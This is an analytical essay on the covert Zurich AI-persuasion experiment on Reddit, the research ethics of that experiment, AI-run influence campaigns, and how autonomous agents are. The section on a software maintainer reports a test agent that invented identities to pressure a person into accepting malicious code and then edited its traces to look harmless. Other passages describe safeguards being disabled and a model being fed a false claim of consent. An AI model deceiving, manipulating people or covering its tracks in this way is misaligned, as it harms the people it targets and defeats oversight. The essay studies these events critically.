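| Five accounts and an objection | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Five accounts | 4 | 15 | 2 |

Simulation A exaggerates every effect but ranks the effects correctly, so it would be useful for choosing what to test next. Simulation B estimates their sizes much more accurately, with an average error of 1.7 points compared with 7.7 for A, but its ranking would lead researchers to test the wrong interventions. A council deciding how worried to be needs accurate effect sizes, while a platform choosing among defences may only need the correct ranking.

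A simulation's good record of matching people's behavior would apply only to the model, prompts and kinds of issue that researchers had tested. If a company replaced the model, researchers would have to repeat at least some of the comparisons with people.

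## Consent, deception and harm to online communities

Researchers normally need people's consent to experiment on them, but not to run a simulation. The dispute over the University of Zurich experiment is about whether the team had good enough reasons to proceed without consent. The researchers said that asking users of r/ChangeMyView first would have ruined the test. Critics were unusually harsh. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) takes its title from a remark by Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who has studied online communities for over twenty years.

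### What researchers owe participants

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning its purpose, procedures and risks. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained it from every participant in their 2025 survey experiments, and three review bodies approved the experiments.

Deception with debriefing means misleading participants about part of a study and telling them the truth afterwards. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* describes a common version, in which researchers say a study is about news in general and reveal at the end that it was about fake news. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, researchers told some participants that a real video was a deepfake, then corrected this in a special debrief. In both cases, participants know they are in a study and are wrong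 only about what it tests.

A study must usually pose minimal risk before these rules can be relaxed. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst defines a low-risk study as one that carries only the sort of risk people face in daily life.

Community consent is permission from whoever is responsible for a shared space. Hurst's example is a school, where researchers ask the administration for permission before they visit. They need this permission as well as the consent of pupils and parents. Hurst thinks the Zurich team should likewise have asked the moderators of r/ChangeMyView first.

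Ethics committees can sometimes waive individual consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne et al., 2025) lists four conditions from a 2009 version of the US federal rules. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights and welfare, the research must not be practicable without the waiver, and participants must get further information afterwards where appropriate. Hurst would also ask whether the knowledge gained justifies the waiver, and would let people withdraw their data once they learn of the study. The US rules don't govern a Swiss study, but the two lists are similar enough to serve as a rough standard.

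### The researchers' argument

The team defended the experiment in its message to the moderators and in later comments on Reddit. Put together, the defence runs roughly as follows:

1. Covert persuasion by AI is a serious danger to society, so measuring it is crucial.
2. Only people who are unaware of the persuasion can give a valid test, because that is how they would meet it from a bad actor.
3. The experiment was controlled and low-risk, since a researcher checked every comment.
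4. So the team was justified in going without consent and breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers believed the potential benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks and hoped their work would help online communities protect users from malicious AI.

Few critics dispute the first premise. Logan MacGregor, the moderator who told Ho the experiment left him feeling violated, also said that the researchers were right about the challenges of AI and that he thought they meant well.

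The subject is important, but that doesn't make every study of it valuable. The CMV Mod Team say that the experiment demonstrated nothing new. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin makes a milder point in The Atlantic, that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most humans. The moderators' claim goes too far, since a laboratory can't show how people respond when they don't know they are in a study. But this experiment couldn't show that well either, because it had no control group and more than half of the posts were missing from the analysis.

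Dominique Sprumont, who heads a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". The personalization test illustrates this. If the researchers split the 1,061 posts evenly, they built profiles for about 350 of them. With the posts that survived deletion, they could reliably have detected only a gap of about 13 percentage points or more between personalized and generic comments, such as 30% against 17%. They may have hoped for a gap that large, but if it was smaller, they would probably have profiled hundreds of people without learning whether personalization made a difference.

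### What users had to be unaware of

The second premise conflates three kinds of unawareness. A user might not know that a comment is meant to persuade them, that an AI wrote it, or that they are in an experiment.

Posters on r/ChangeMyView ask people to change their minds, so they generally expect attempts at persuasion. Researchers can study people who think they are talking to a human by recruiting participants who consent to take part. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants gave informed consent and described a conspiracy theory they believed in. The researchers labelled the chatbot "AI" for some and "human" for others, and added a delay to the "human" version to make the label more believable.

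Only the third kind of unawareness is incompatible with ordinary consent. It probably matters, since people in a study may read more carefully or be more polite than they would be at home. So the second premise is partly right, but it justifies much less than what the team did.

This argument is only a reason not to tell the posters. The moderators could have known about the experiment without affecting how anybody on the forum responded to a comment. They say they would have refused, which makes asking them inconvenient for the researchers but not impracticable.

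The best argument against giving moderators a veto is that gatekeepers can abuse it. If every study of a platform needed permission from whoever runs it, a company could block any research that might embarrass it. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research is a network that defends the right to study technology's effects on society. Its statement, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), calls the Zurich experiment plainly unethical. But it also warns that companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict public-interest research, while running experiments on users themselves.

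These positions are compatible. Collecting public posts to check a company's claims doesn't change what anybody reads, whereas posting AI comments does. Volunteers who want only humans posting on their forum also have a different interest from a company that wants to avoid bad publicity. A rule requiring researchers to ask a community before intervening in it would not affect most platform audits.

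The second premise also fails to justify the invented identities. The team could have hidden that its accounts were run by AI without having one claim to be a survivor of statutory rape. None of the three conditions was designed to compare comments with and without an invented identity, so these lies added to the deception without helping to answer a research question. This remains a problem even though the team could argue that a realistic test has to include lies because real manipulators lie.

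In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. Sen and colleagues use these trials as a model for social research that exposes people to something harmful, and one of the standards they list is to use the lowest dose that will work. The Zurich accounts used much more deception than the team's questions required. The people they interacted with also didn't know they were part of an experiment, whereas volunteers in a challenge study know they will be infected.

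### Whether the harm was minimal

The researchers pointed out that their 13 remaining accounts made 10 to 15 posts a day on a forum that received about 7,000 a day, which is around 0.2% of the total. That small share does not reduce the effect of a comment on the person who received it.

They also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. That is hard to reconcile with the account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. Another comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths, and The Atlantic found one that saw some merit in the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center. The programmer Simon Willison asks how the human check is consistent with a comment in which the account markusruscht claimed a political identity. The reviewers may have been looking for threats or slurs, and so missed the harm that critics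 cared about most.

#### Invented experience

Hurst told Horizons that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. This argument is weaker for Reddit, where people often share them, so reading one more such story could count as an ordinary risk of using the site.

A reader who replied to the supposed abuse survivor by sharing their own experience would have been confiding in a program that researchers were running to study what persuades people. The university told the moderators that risks such as trauma were minimal, but the part of its reply that the moderators published includes no evidence from anyone who had received a comment.

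The account that posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter could harm people who had never visited the forum. A reader who knows few Black people might take the comment as evidence of what Black people think, even though a language model wrote it. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research lists the marginalized groups that the AI impersonated among those the researchers wronged.

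An anonymous commenter on Retraction Watch's report argued that the source of the words shouldn't matter, especially on a forum where everyone uses a pseudonym. This is reasonable for pure argument, but not for testimony. The case for paying physics teachers more is equally good or bad whoever makes it. But if someone who favours a ban on paid surrogacy reads a comment from a woman who says she was a surrogate and was glad of it, the comment is worth something only if she exists.

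#### Profiles of the posters

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the model's instructions for inferring a poster's attributes. The model was to look for clues such as regional slang, hints about time zones and references to college or retirement, and could answer "unknown".

The AI read only public posts, but someone who mentions a local sports team in one discussion and their retirement in another may not expect anyone to combine those details into a profile and use it to change their mind.

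These instructions falsely stated that users had consented. Lying to a language model can remove a safeguard, although the lie doesn't by itself hurt the people the model profiles. The false statement also suggests that whoever wrote the instructions knew that consent would have made the profiling acceptable.

#### Trust in the forum

The moderators argue that "community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, quoted by Retraction Watch, asks whether people will now trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't. A review that considers only the risk to each poster would miss these effects on the community. Medical challenge studies have a similar problem because a volunteer may infect someone who never agreed to take part.

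Another anonymous reader at Retraction Watch replied that this trust was already misplaced. The reader is partly right, because people who assume that every account is human are easier to deceive, and the experiment showed that the assumption was wrong. But the team could have warned the forum about AI accounts without adding 34 of its own.

Researchers could estimate how much damage the disclosure did by comparing changes in the number of posts, returning users and deltas on r/ChangeMyView after the announcement with changes on similar forums. Without such a comparison, the harm to trust is plausible but unmeasured.

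A debrief may not repair all of this. The accounts won 137 deltas, some perhaps with false testimony, and people don't reliably discount a story even after learning that it was invented. The deepfake study found that fake videos continued to influence people despite transparency warnings.

### Why low risk would not settle it

The experiment could have wronged people even if it harmed nobody, because consent does more than protect people from harm. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that consent underpins respect for persons and supports their autonomy. She accepts that research of high social value can justify deception, but says that researchers should also consider a study's social value and engage with the community when they plan it.

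Autonomy matters especially when an experiment tries to change people's beliefs. Posters on r/ChangeMyView had agreed to have their views challenged, but on a forum that bans undisclosed AI. The team relied on the posters' openness while breaking one of the conditions under which they had offered it. Sprumont objected to the deception and also to the deliberate breaking of rules on which the community's trust depends.

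The lack of consent doesn't fully explain the reaction. Oda and colleagues also experimented on Reddit users without consent when they handed out symbolic awards. Their "human" account described itself as a longtime fan of Reddit, although the researchers automated the awards with software. They decided against a debrief because users see so much content that they probably wouldn't remember the award. That decision fails Hurst's test of telling people as soon as possible. But a forgettable message of praise poses about as little risk as an experiment can. It is harder to call the Zurich team's comments minimal risk, because the team selected them to change people's minds.

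Several scholars told The Atlantic that the Zurich experiment compared badly even with Facebook's notorious study of emotional contagion. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered users' feeds to test whether seeing more or less positive content affected what they posted, and found a slight effect. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder thought the Reddit experiment felt much more personal to those affected. The Zurich accounts wrote to people, whereas Facebook had changed which posts they saw.

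A narrower experiment would have been easier to defend. The researchers could have used arguments without invented biographies or profiles, left some posts alone as a control group, and asked the moderators first. The moderators say that even a properly designed study would be unethical if researchers didn't ask them first.

### From the ethics review to the aftermath

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* traces the project to April 2024, when the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received an application for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization. Only one of the four involved chatbots in online forums. The table below lists later events.

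| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The ethics committee receives the application. It later calls the forum study "exceptionally challenging" and recommends a better justification, informing participants as much as possible, and full compliance with platform rules. | Research Live |
| September 2024 | The lead researcher leaves the university, by the university's account. | Swissinfo |
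| November 2024 to March 2025 | The AI accounts post on r/ChangeMyView. | Jaidka and Ahmed |
| 17 March 2025 | The researchers notify the moderators, who later file a complaint with the university. | Jaidka and Ahmed; CMV Mod Team |
| By 26 April 2025 | The university tells the moderators that it has formally warned the principal investigator, that the risks were minimal, and that its ethics commission can't block publication. | CMV Mod Team |
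| 26 April 2025 | The moderators tell the forum. | CMV Mod Team |
| 28 April 2025 | Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announces "formal legal demands" and says that Reddit has banned the accounts. | 404 Media |
| By 30 April 2025 | The researchers decide not to publish. The university promises an investigation and stricter reviews. | Ho |

By Jaidka and Ahmed's own chronology, the experiment had already ended before the backlash, which stopped the publication. In places, however, they write that the backlash halted the experiment.

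The researchers told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and later that the ethics committee had recognized that prior consent was impractical. The university says the committee's role is to give advice, which is not legally binding. Both accounts could be accurate, because a committee could accept that full consent was impossible and still ask the researchers to tell participants as much as they could. But the committee also asked them to follow the platform's rules, and they admit they didn't.

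The study also changed after the review. The moderators say the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. Apparently the university also let researchers submit a group of studies together before they had settled the details of each. Under this system, researchers can easily carry out a different experiment from the one the committee approved, particularly if its advice is not binding.

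The researchers offered to debrief the forum when they contacted its moderators. According to The Atlantic, the researchers seemed surprised by the hostile response, and at first refused to apologize or withhold publication. The moderators waited for the university's reply before telling users, so the announcement came 40 days after the researchers contacted them. Users who had argued with an AI account in November found out more than five months later, if they saw the announcement.

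Within days of the disclosure, the researchers reversed their position and offered a "full and deeply felt apology". Research Live reports that they also promised never to use the dataset again. One of them told Giovanni Spitale, a scholar at the same university, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. The university and the moderators have kept the researchers' names private.

It is still unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had started the experiment only after leaving, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time. It concluded that responsibility lay with the researchers. Yet a university official confirmed to Retraction Watch that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, which would be unusual if that person had already left. The principal investigator and the lead researcher may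 have been different people, or the warning may have gone to a former employee.

Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users. She had not opened a formal investigation, and first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

By late May 2025, Reddit had increased its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Limited searches in English and German up to October 2026 found no published outcome of the university's investigation, Reddit's legal demands or any data-protection inquiry. Some of these may have ended privately.

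### Whether to publish the results

The university first argued that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the importance of the insights. The moderators replied that publication would encourage other researchers to break the rules too, and that losing the paper was a reasonable penalty for doing so.

There are reasonable arguments both for and against publishing the results. Nobody could undo the experiment by then, and withholding the results would not help the people it had deceived. But researchers choose their methods partly according to what they can publish. If a journal accepts the results of a covert experiment and the only penalty is a warning, an ambitious researcher might reasonably conclude that running one is good for their career.

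The researchers decided not to publish, but copies of the interim abstract still circulate, and Horizons introduces its interview by repeating that the AI was three to six times more successful than humans. The data that could confirm or correct this claim are not public. Giving them to an independent group, with no publication credit for the original team, would have let somebody check the deleted posts while keeping most of the deterrent effect of not publishing. The researchers' promise to end all use of the dataset seems to rule this out.

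### Other ways to run the experiment

Every alternative has limitations, which may or may not be worse than those of the Zurich design. That study had no control group and lost half of its posts, even though it did not obtain anyone's consent.

#### Archived threads

The moderators' preferred example is OpenAI's work with downloaded threads, in which no poster had to read an AI comment. Testers judged the arguments instead, so the work could not measure the main outcome, which is whether the original posters changed their minds.

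Archived threads don't completely solve the problem of consent either. OpenAI has an agreement to use Reddit's content, but it is between the two companies. The moderators accept this kind of work because it observes people and doesn't manipulate them. They told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers, especially those who approach them beforehand, and they keep a list of studies the forum has taken part in.

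#### Consent without knowing which partner is AI

Participants can consent to a study without knowing whether they will talk to a person or an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, German participants signed a consent form and then sat in a virtual waiting room for 50 seconds, supposedly while the program looked for another participant of the same gender. Some who were told to expect a human talked with an AI. According to the study's full title, the AI created more closeness than humans did only when people thought it was human.

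That result supports the Zurich team's view that open disclosure can change what researchers measure. It also shows that researchers can study the difference with consenting participants. Consent in this study was imperfect because the form contained the false information, but all the participants knew they were in an experiment, and an ethics committee had approved it.

Researchers who give up the live setting could recover some of it by asking for consent well in advance. Suppose 2,000 regular users of a forum agree that an AI account may reply to one of their posts at some point in the next six months. The researchers randomly choose half of them to get a reply, and tell each person a week later. People would be suspicious at first, but would probably think about it less as the months passed. The volunteers might be unusually trusting or unusually interested in AI, so the results might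 not apply to everyone. Other readers of the thread would also see the reply without having consented, so the researchers would still need the moderators' permission.

#### Trials agreed with moderators

Moderators could announce that some comments over the next three months will come from AI, without saying which, and let posters opt out. The program would leave a random half of the remaining posts alone. Researchers would then compare how often posters in each half awarded a delta to anyone.

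This design would supply the control group that the Zurich experiment lacked, without needing an enormous trial. If 30% of posts normally ended with a delta and AI comments raised that to 36%, about 1,000 posts in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 2,000 is around twice the number of posts in the Zurich team's interim results.

The announcement would probably make everyone more suspicious of human and AI comments alike. The comparison between the two halves of the experiment would remain fair because the announcement would apply to both, but the effect might be smaller than that of a secret campaign. The moderators might also refuse, as those of r/ChangeMyView say they would have. Another forum might agree, but a forum that welcomes AI experiments is unlikely to be typical.

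#### Openly declared bots

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an agent that commented on YouTube videos about diet culture and the "manosphere" from an account that identified itself as an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or disclosed that they came from a bot. Some later comments led to real discussions, but one user just replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis.

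The label therefore affects both who sees a comment and who takes it seriously, so an experiment like this can't estimate what a covert account would achieve. A label also doesn't make an account welcome, and the researchers don't seem to have asked the commenters whether they wanted to debate a bot.

A declared bot can still be useful when a study isn't about deception. The full title of *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) adds that this happened even when the bot was transparently disclosed as AI. The University of Zurich's own political science department helped fund the study.

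None of these designs reproduces the experience of arguing with a hidden AI without knowing that research is going on. If studying that requires deceiving people on a live forum, researchers might have to accept not knowing the exact size of the effect. Consented experiments could still give an estimate, and a platform doesn't need a precise number to start looking for undisclosed bots.

### Reusing the released comments

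Jaidka and Ahmed treated the AI comments in the released archive as posts by non-humans that contained no personally identifiable information, so their work was exempt from ethics review. In their view, ignoring the episode would not reduce the risks, and studying what the AI wrote could help improve the rules for future research.

That is a fairly strong case, because analysing the archive doesn't deceive anyone again or give the original team a publication. The moderators also left the comments visible at first because users had "a right to know" what the accounts had posted, although letting people read the comments isn't quite the same as agreeing to research on them.

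The comments can raise privacy concerns even though an AI wrote them, because they were addressed to real people. At least one of the comments reprinted in Jaidka and Ahmed's paper quotes the poster, and a comment from the Personalization condition might reflect what the model had guessed about its reader. More than half of the posts in the interim results were later deleted. The archive probably contains replies to many of those posts, and these replies may summarize something that the poster chose to remove.

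Ethics approval doesn't guarantee that a community will accept the research. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who said they had approval but retracted their paper after extensive complaints and apologized for distressing the community. Many researchers may never ask for approval. A 2021 review of studies using Reddit data found that only 13.9% mentioned a term such as "institutional review board".

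Reusing the AI comments seems acceptable if researchers take some care. They could remove links to threads, paraphrase quotations from posters and leave out replies to deleted posts. They could also ask the moderators for permission, which would fit Jaidka and Ahmed's suggestion that future guidelines may need to include community consultation. Permission will matter more for the next step Jaidka and Ahmed propose, comparing the AI comments with human comments from the same threads. The people who wrote those comments didn't agree to the first experiment, and some may not want their comments used as a control in a second study.

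## How much of an influence campaign agents can run themselves

An AI system that writes persuasive messages can't necessarily run an influence campaign. Running one also involves setting the goal, keeping each account's identity consistent, choosing whom to approach, noticing what is working, and recovering when a platform bans accounts. In the experiments so far, researchers mostly did this work themselves or left it out.

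### Who did what in the experiments

| Function | Zurich experiment | *Belief Cascades* simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Researchers | Researchers |
| Writing messages | Language models | Language models |
| Approving messages | A researcher, for every comment | Nobody |
| Keeping identities consistent | No step in the published pipeline | Researchers wrote the agents' roles |
| Choosing targets | A program, from new posts | Mostly the network and the feed |
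| Reading feedback | No step in the published pipeline | Persuaders read their feeds before acting |
| Recovering from bans | No step in the published pipeline | Not tested |

The Zurich accounts had an easier goal than campaign accounts would. They only had to oppose whatever each poster believed, so an account could argue for a policy one day and against it another. An account campaigning for a bus lane has to stay on one side for months, in front of neighbours who may remember what it said.

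The accounts also didn't choose their targets strategically. The program took whatever suitable posts came in, whereas a campaign would look for people who are wavering.

*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the accounts collected over 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. But the published pipeline did not use this feedback to improve later comments. When Reddit shadow-banned most of the accounts, the experiment continued with the rest.

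Simulated agents have had more freedom, but within rules that researchers fixed in advance. In *Belief Cascades*, the agents being persuaded chose from a fixed list of actions, and the persuaders never changed their goal. IO Factory came closer to a self-run campaign because its hidden manager could revise the operators' guidance, but it still followed ten phases written by the researchers.

Neither approach tested whether agents can run a long influence campaign on their own. The Zurich experiment lasted four months, but its AI made few decisions. The simulated agents made more of their own decisions, but they did not have to persuade real people or avoid removal by a real platform.

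### Campaigns seen in use

An early case is fox8, a network of over a thousand Twitter accounts that Filippo Menczer's research group uncovered in 2023. Its operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. The group found the accounts only because the operators failed to filter out posts in which ChatGPT refused an instruction and said it was an AI language model. The Zurich abstract cites the group's paper when suggesting that AI botnets could "seamlessly blend" into online communities, although these refusals exposed fox8. They show that ChatGPT wrote the posts but not that it planned any part of the campaign.

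On 18 September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run influence campaigns with very little human involvement. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* carries a shortened version of the story. Hundreds of agents, built on freely available Chinese models, opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. In most cases, the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. The story relies largely on unnamed US officials and security researchers. They traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a summary of the story, includes the assessment that the campaigns were relatively crude.

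In the Iranian campaign, accounts posing as ordinary Americans shared memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and gained nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published three weeks before the Times story, describes what looks like the same operation. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that used the same tactics. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

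The two descriptions differ on how much the AI did. The Times's sources describe agents that opened and ran the accounts, while Meta describes human operators who used AI for some of the content. If both describe the same operation, Meta may have been able to see what the accounts did but not whether a person or a program was controlling them. US intelligence may have had better evidence, but nobody has published it.

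Maor Sellek, co-founder of the Israeli firm IntelEye, told the Times that the company was running a defensive experiment to learn how models could be misused, and that it does not operate influence campaigns. According to the Israeli news site ynet, he said that IntelEye had bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that AI agents had run about 1,000 of them. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek chose the topics and wrote the posts without direct human involvement.

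IntelEye's agents joined arguments about Israel's upcoming elections, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him, so they had no single position to win people over to. Sellek said the agents had limited success in engaging users, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Meta told the Times that its automated systems had removed most of the accounts. Sellek also conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment. The experiment has a consent problem much like Zurich's.

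Agents can save people a lot of work without taking over the strategy. Every influence network in Meta's report used some form of generative AI. The most automated was a commercial operation based in Israel, with 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts. Its clusters of fake accounts wrote comments to make the main accounts look popular. Meta says such systems need "minimal human intervention per unit of output". That can be true even when a person makes all the important decisions, for example by spending a week designing a campaign that then posts 100,000 comments.

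Self-run campaigns also don't seem to be standard practice yet. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a blog post by the company Two Six Technologies, examines fake accounts on X linked to Russia and China from 2024 to 2026. Their number of posts halved, while the number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The operators mostly reused old accounts and made little use of agents to create new ones. The company suggests that the operators may lack the skills, or that X's defences may be good enough to stop them. The figures include only accounts identified as fake, so they might miss a very successful swarm.

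### An agent that pressured a software maintainer

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an agent it was testing had tried to manipulate a real person. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It proposed malicious code for a public software project, researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it open internet access and disabled Anthropic's misuse filters. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

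The agent ran several parts of a campaign by itself. It chose a target, created identities, and responded to feedback. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. In another case, an agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

This is better evidence of autonomy than anything in the Zurich experiment, but it is very different from a political campaign. The goal came from AISI's challenge, and the attempt failed within four days. Agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs, and most of what they did in those runs was part of one agent's sustained effort. The maintainer also had a good reason to be suspicious, since checking code from strangers is part of the job, while the shopkeeper on the neighbourhood forum doesn't read comments about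 bus lanes with the same suspicion.

### The argument that swarms could move a population

Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms with the five properties they list could change opinion across a society. Broken into steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. AI agents can write messages that persuade people.
2. Running thousands of agents costs little.
3. The agents can coordinate while looking like independent people.
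4. Platforms and users can't reliably detect them.
5. So whoever controls a swarm can shift the opinion of a population.

The claim about persuasive messages has the strongest experimental support, at least for people who agreed to have a conversation. The evidence from a live platform is weaker because the Zurich comparison with human commenters was not randomized.

The claim about cost is true of text, but finding an audience can be expensive. One Russian network in Meta's report invented a think tank with AI-generated analysts who had matching photos and videos. It spent around $6,400 on ads and had about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram, which works out to at least $16 per follower. The commercial Israeli network spent only around $100 on ads and had about 248,000 followers on Instagram. But Meta doesn't say how many of those followers were real people, and this network specialized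 in making its own accounts look popular.

Agents can clearly coordinate in a technical sense, but coordination may not make them more persuasive. The group-chat experiments gave only weak evidence that several agents change more minds than one.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Users of r/ChangeMyView rarely, if ever, voiced suspicions about the AI accounts, while Reddit's systems caught most of them. Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade them by varying their style and timing. Meta says that detection based on behaviour still works against campaigns that use AI, but it bases this on the networks it caught, and its report wouldn't include any that escaped. Detection can also come too late. If the Times and Meta describe the same Iranian network, it had been active for months and gained tens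 of thousands of followers before Meta announced its removal.

No experiment has tested the conclusion, and it also assumes that the messages reach enough people who could be persuaded. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite a case where that assumption seems to have failed. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

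Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, so it may not have failed entirely, and that people working by hand are slow and expensive. AI would remove many of those limits. But a swarm that posts a hundred times as much doesn't give anyone more time to read, and the extra posts might go to the same 1%, so the swarm would also have to be better at finding new readers. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that better platform design could weaken a swarm's effects. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question.

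Some of the harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe don't depend on changing public opinion. A swarm could drive a journalist or local politician out of public life with constant abuse, even if nobody else believed it. The swarm would need only that person's attention, which is much easier to get than a population's. The pressure on the software maintainer was closer to this kind of harm than to mass persuasion.

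### What 16 hours of software work shows

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on estimates of how long each task would take a skilled person. The tasks are mostly software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

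The 16 hours refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model can work unattended. By that measure, a campaign might not be a very long task, since ten minutes of work a day for six months is only 30 hours. It is difficult because the work is spread over 180 days, during which the agent has to remember what each account has said and respond to unexpected events.

A programmer can often run a test and learn within seconds whether the code works, but an agent trying to change opinion mostly sees likes and replies, which may come from people who already agreed with it. As in IO Factory, such signals can be a poor guide to how much opinion has moved. An agent that optimized for replies might provoke arguments rather than persuade people.

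Mistakes are also harder to undo. An agent can usually fix a bug and run the program again, but it can't make a forum's users forget that an account claimed to be both a florist and a pharmacist. If an account has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that exposes it, its chance of lasting 180 days is about 16% (0.99¹⁸⁰). If 50 accounts each have a 0.1% daily chance, the chance that none is exposed in that time is about one in 8,000 (0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰). A campaign can survive losing some accounts, but only if the agent can replace them and the exposed ones don't lead moderators to the rest.

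Unlike most software tasks, a campaign also has people working against it. Moderators change their methods, rivals answer its arguments, and real events can make its message look silly.

METR's measure, how long a task takes a skilled person, is also hard to apply to influence campaigns. METR can say that a task takes 16 hours because skilled people can do it. There may be no such figure for shifting a country's opinion by 5 points and keeping it there, because it isn't clear that a skilled team could do this, however long it had. An AI that matched the Internet Research Agency's staff at every part of the job might, like them, have no detectable effect on opinion.

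### A test of sustained influence

A better test would give agents a goal and then leave them alone for six months. Researchers could set up 100 private forums with 30 volunteers each. All the volunteers would consent to using a forum where some accounts might be AI and might have hidden aims. In half of the forums, chosen at random, agents would try to build support for a policy few people feel strongly about, such as a ban on petrol leaf blowers. In the other half, agents would chat just as often without promoting a position. Volunteers would rate the policy privately every month, and again three months after the agents had left.

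Assigning whole forums to one condition or the other would let persuasion spread among members without reaching the control group. But it would require more people than assigning individuals, because members of a forum influence one another. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and 5% of the variance is between forums, these 3,000 people would give the experiment about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

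Researchers could then test the campaign functions separately:

- To test recovery, moderators would remove some of the agents' accounts at random times, and the researchers would see whether the effect on opinion came back.
- To test the use of feedback, some agents would see the real reactions to their posts and others would see reactions from a different forum. If both did equally well, the agents weren't learning from their audience.
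- To test identity, volunteers working with the researchers would ask accounts about things they had said months earlier.

To separate campaign skill from persuasive skill, the researchers could add another 50 forums where experienced campaigners made all the decisions and used the same model only to write. If the campaigners did much better than the agents, something other than the writing held the agents back. The researchers would also have to log every time a person helped the agents, since a single rescue in the third month could be why a campaign survived to the sixth.

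Volunteers who expect AI accounts might be more suspicious than ordinary users, which would make the agents look weaker. The volunteers would also have agreed to keep coming back, so an agent's success with them would not show that it could find an audience on a busy platform.
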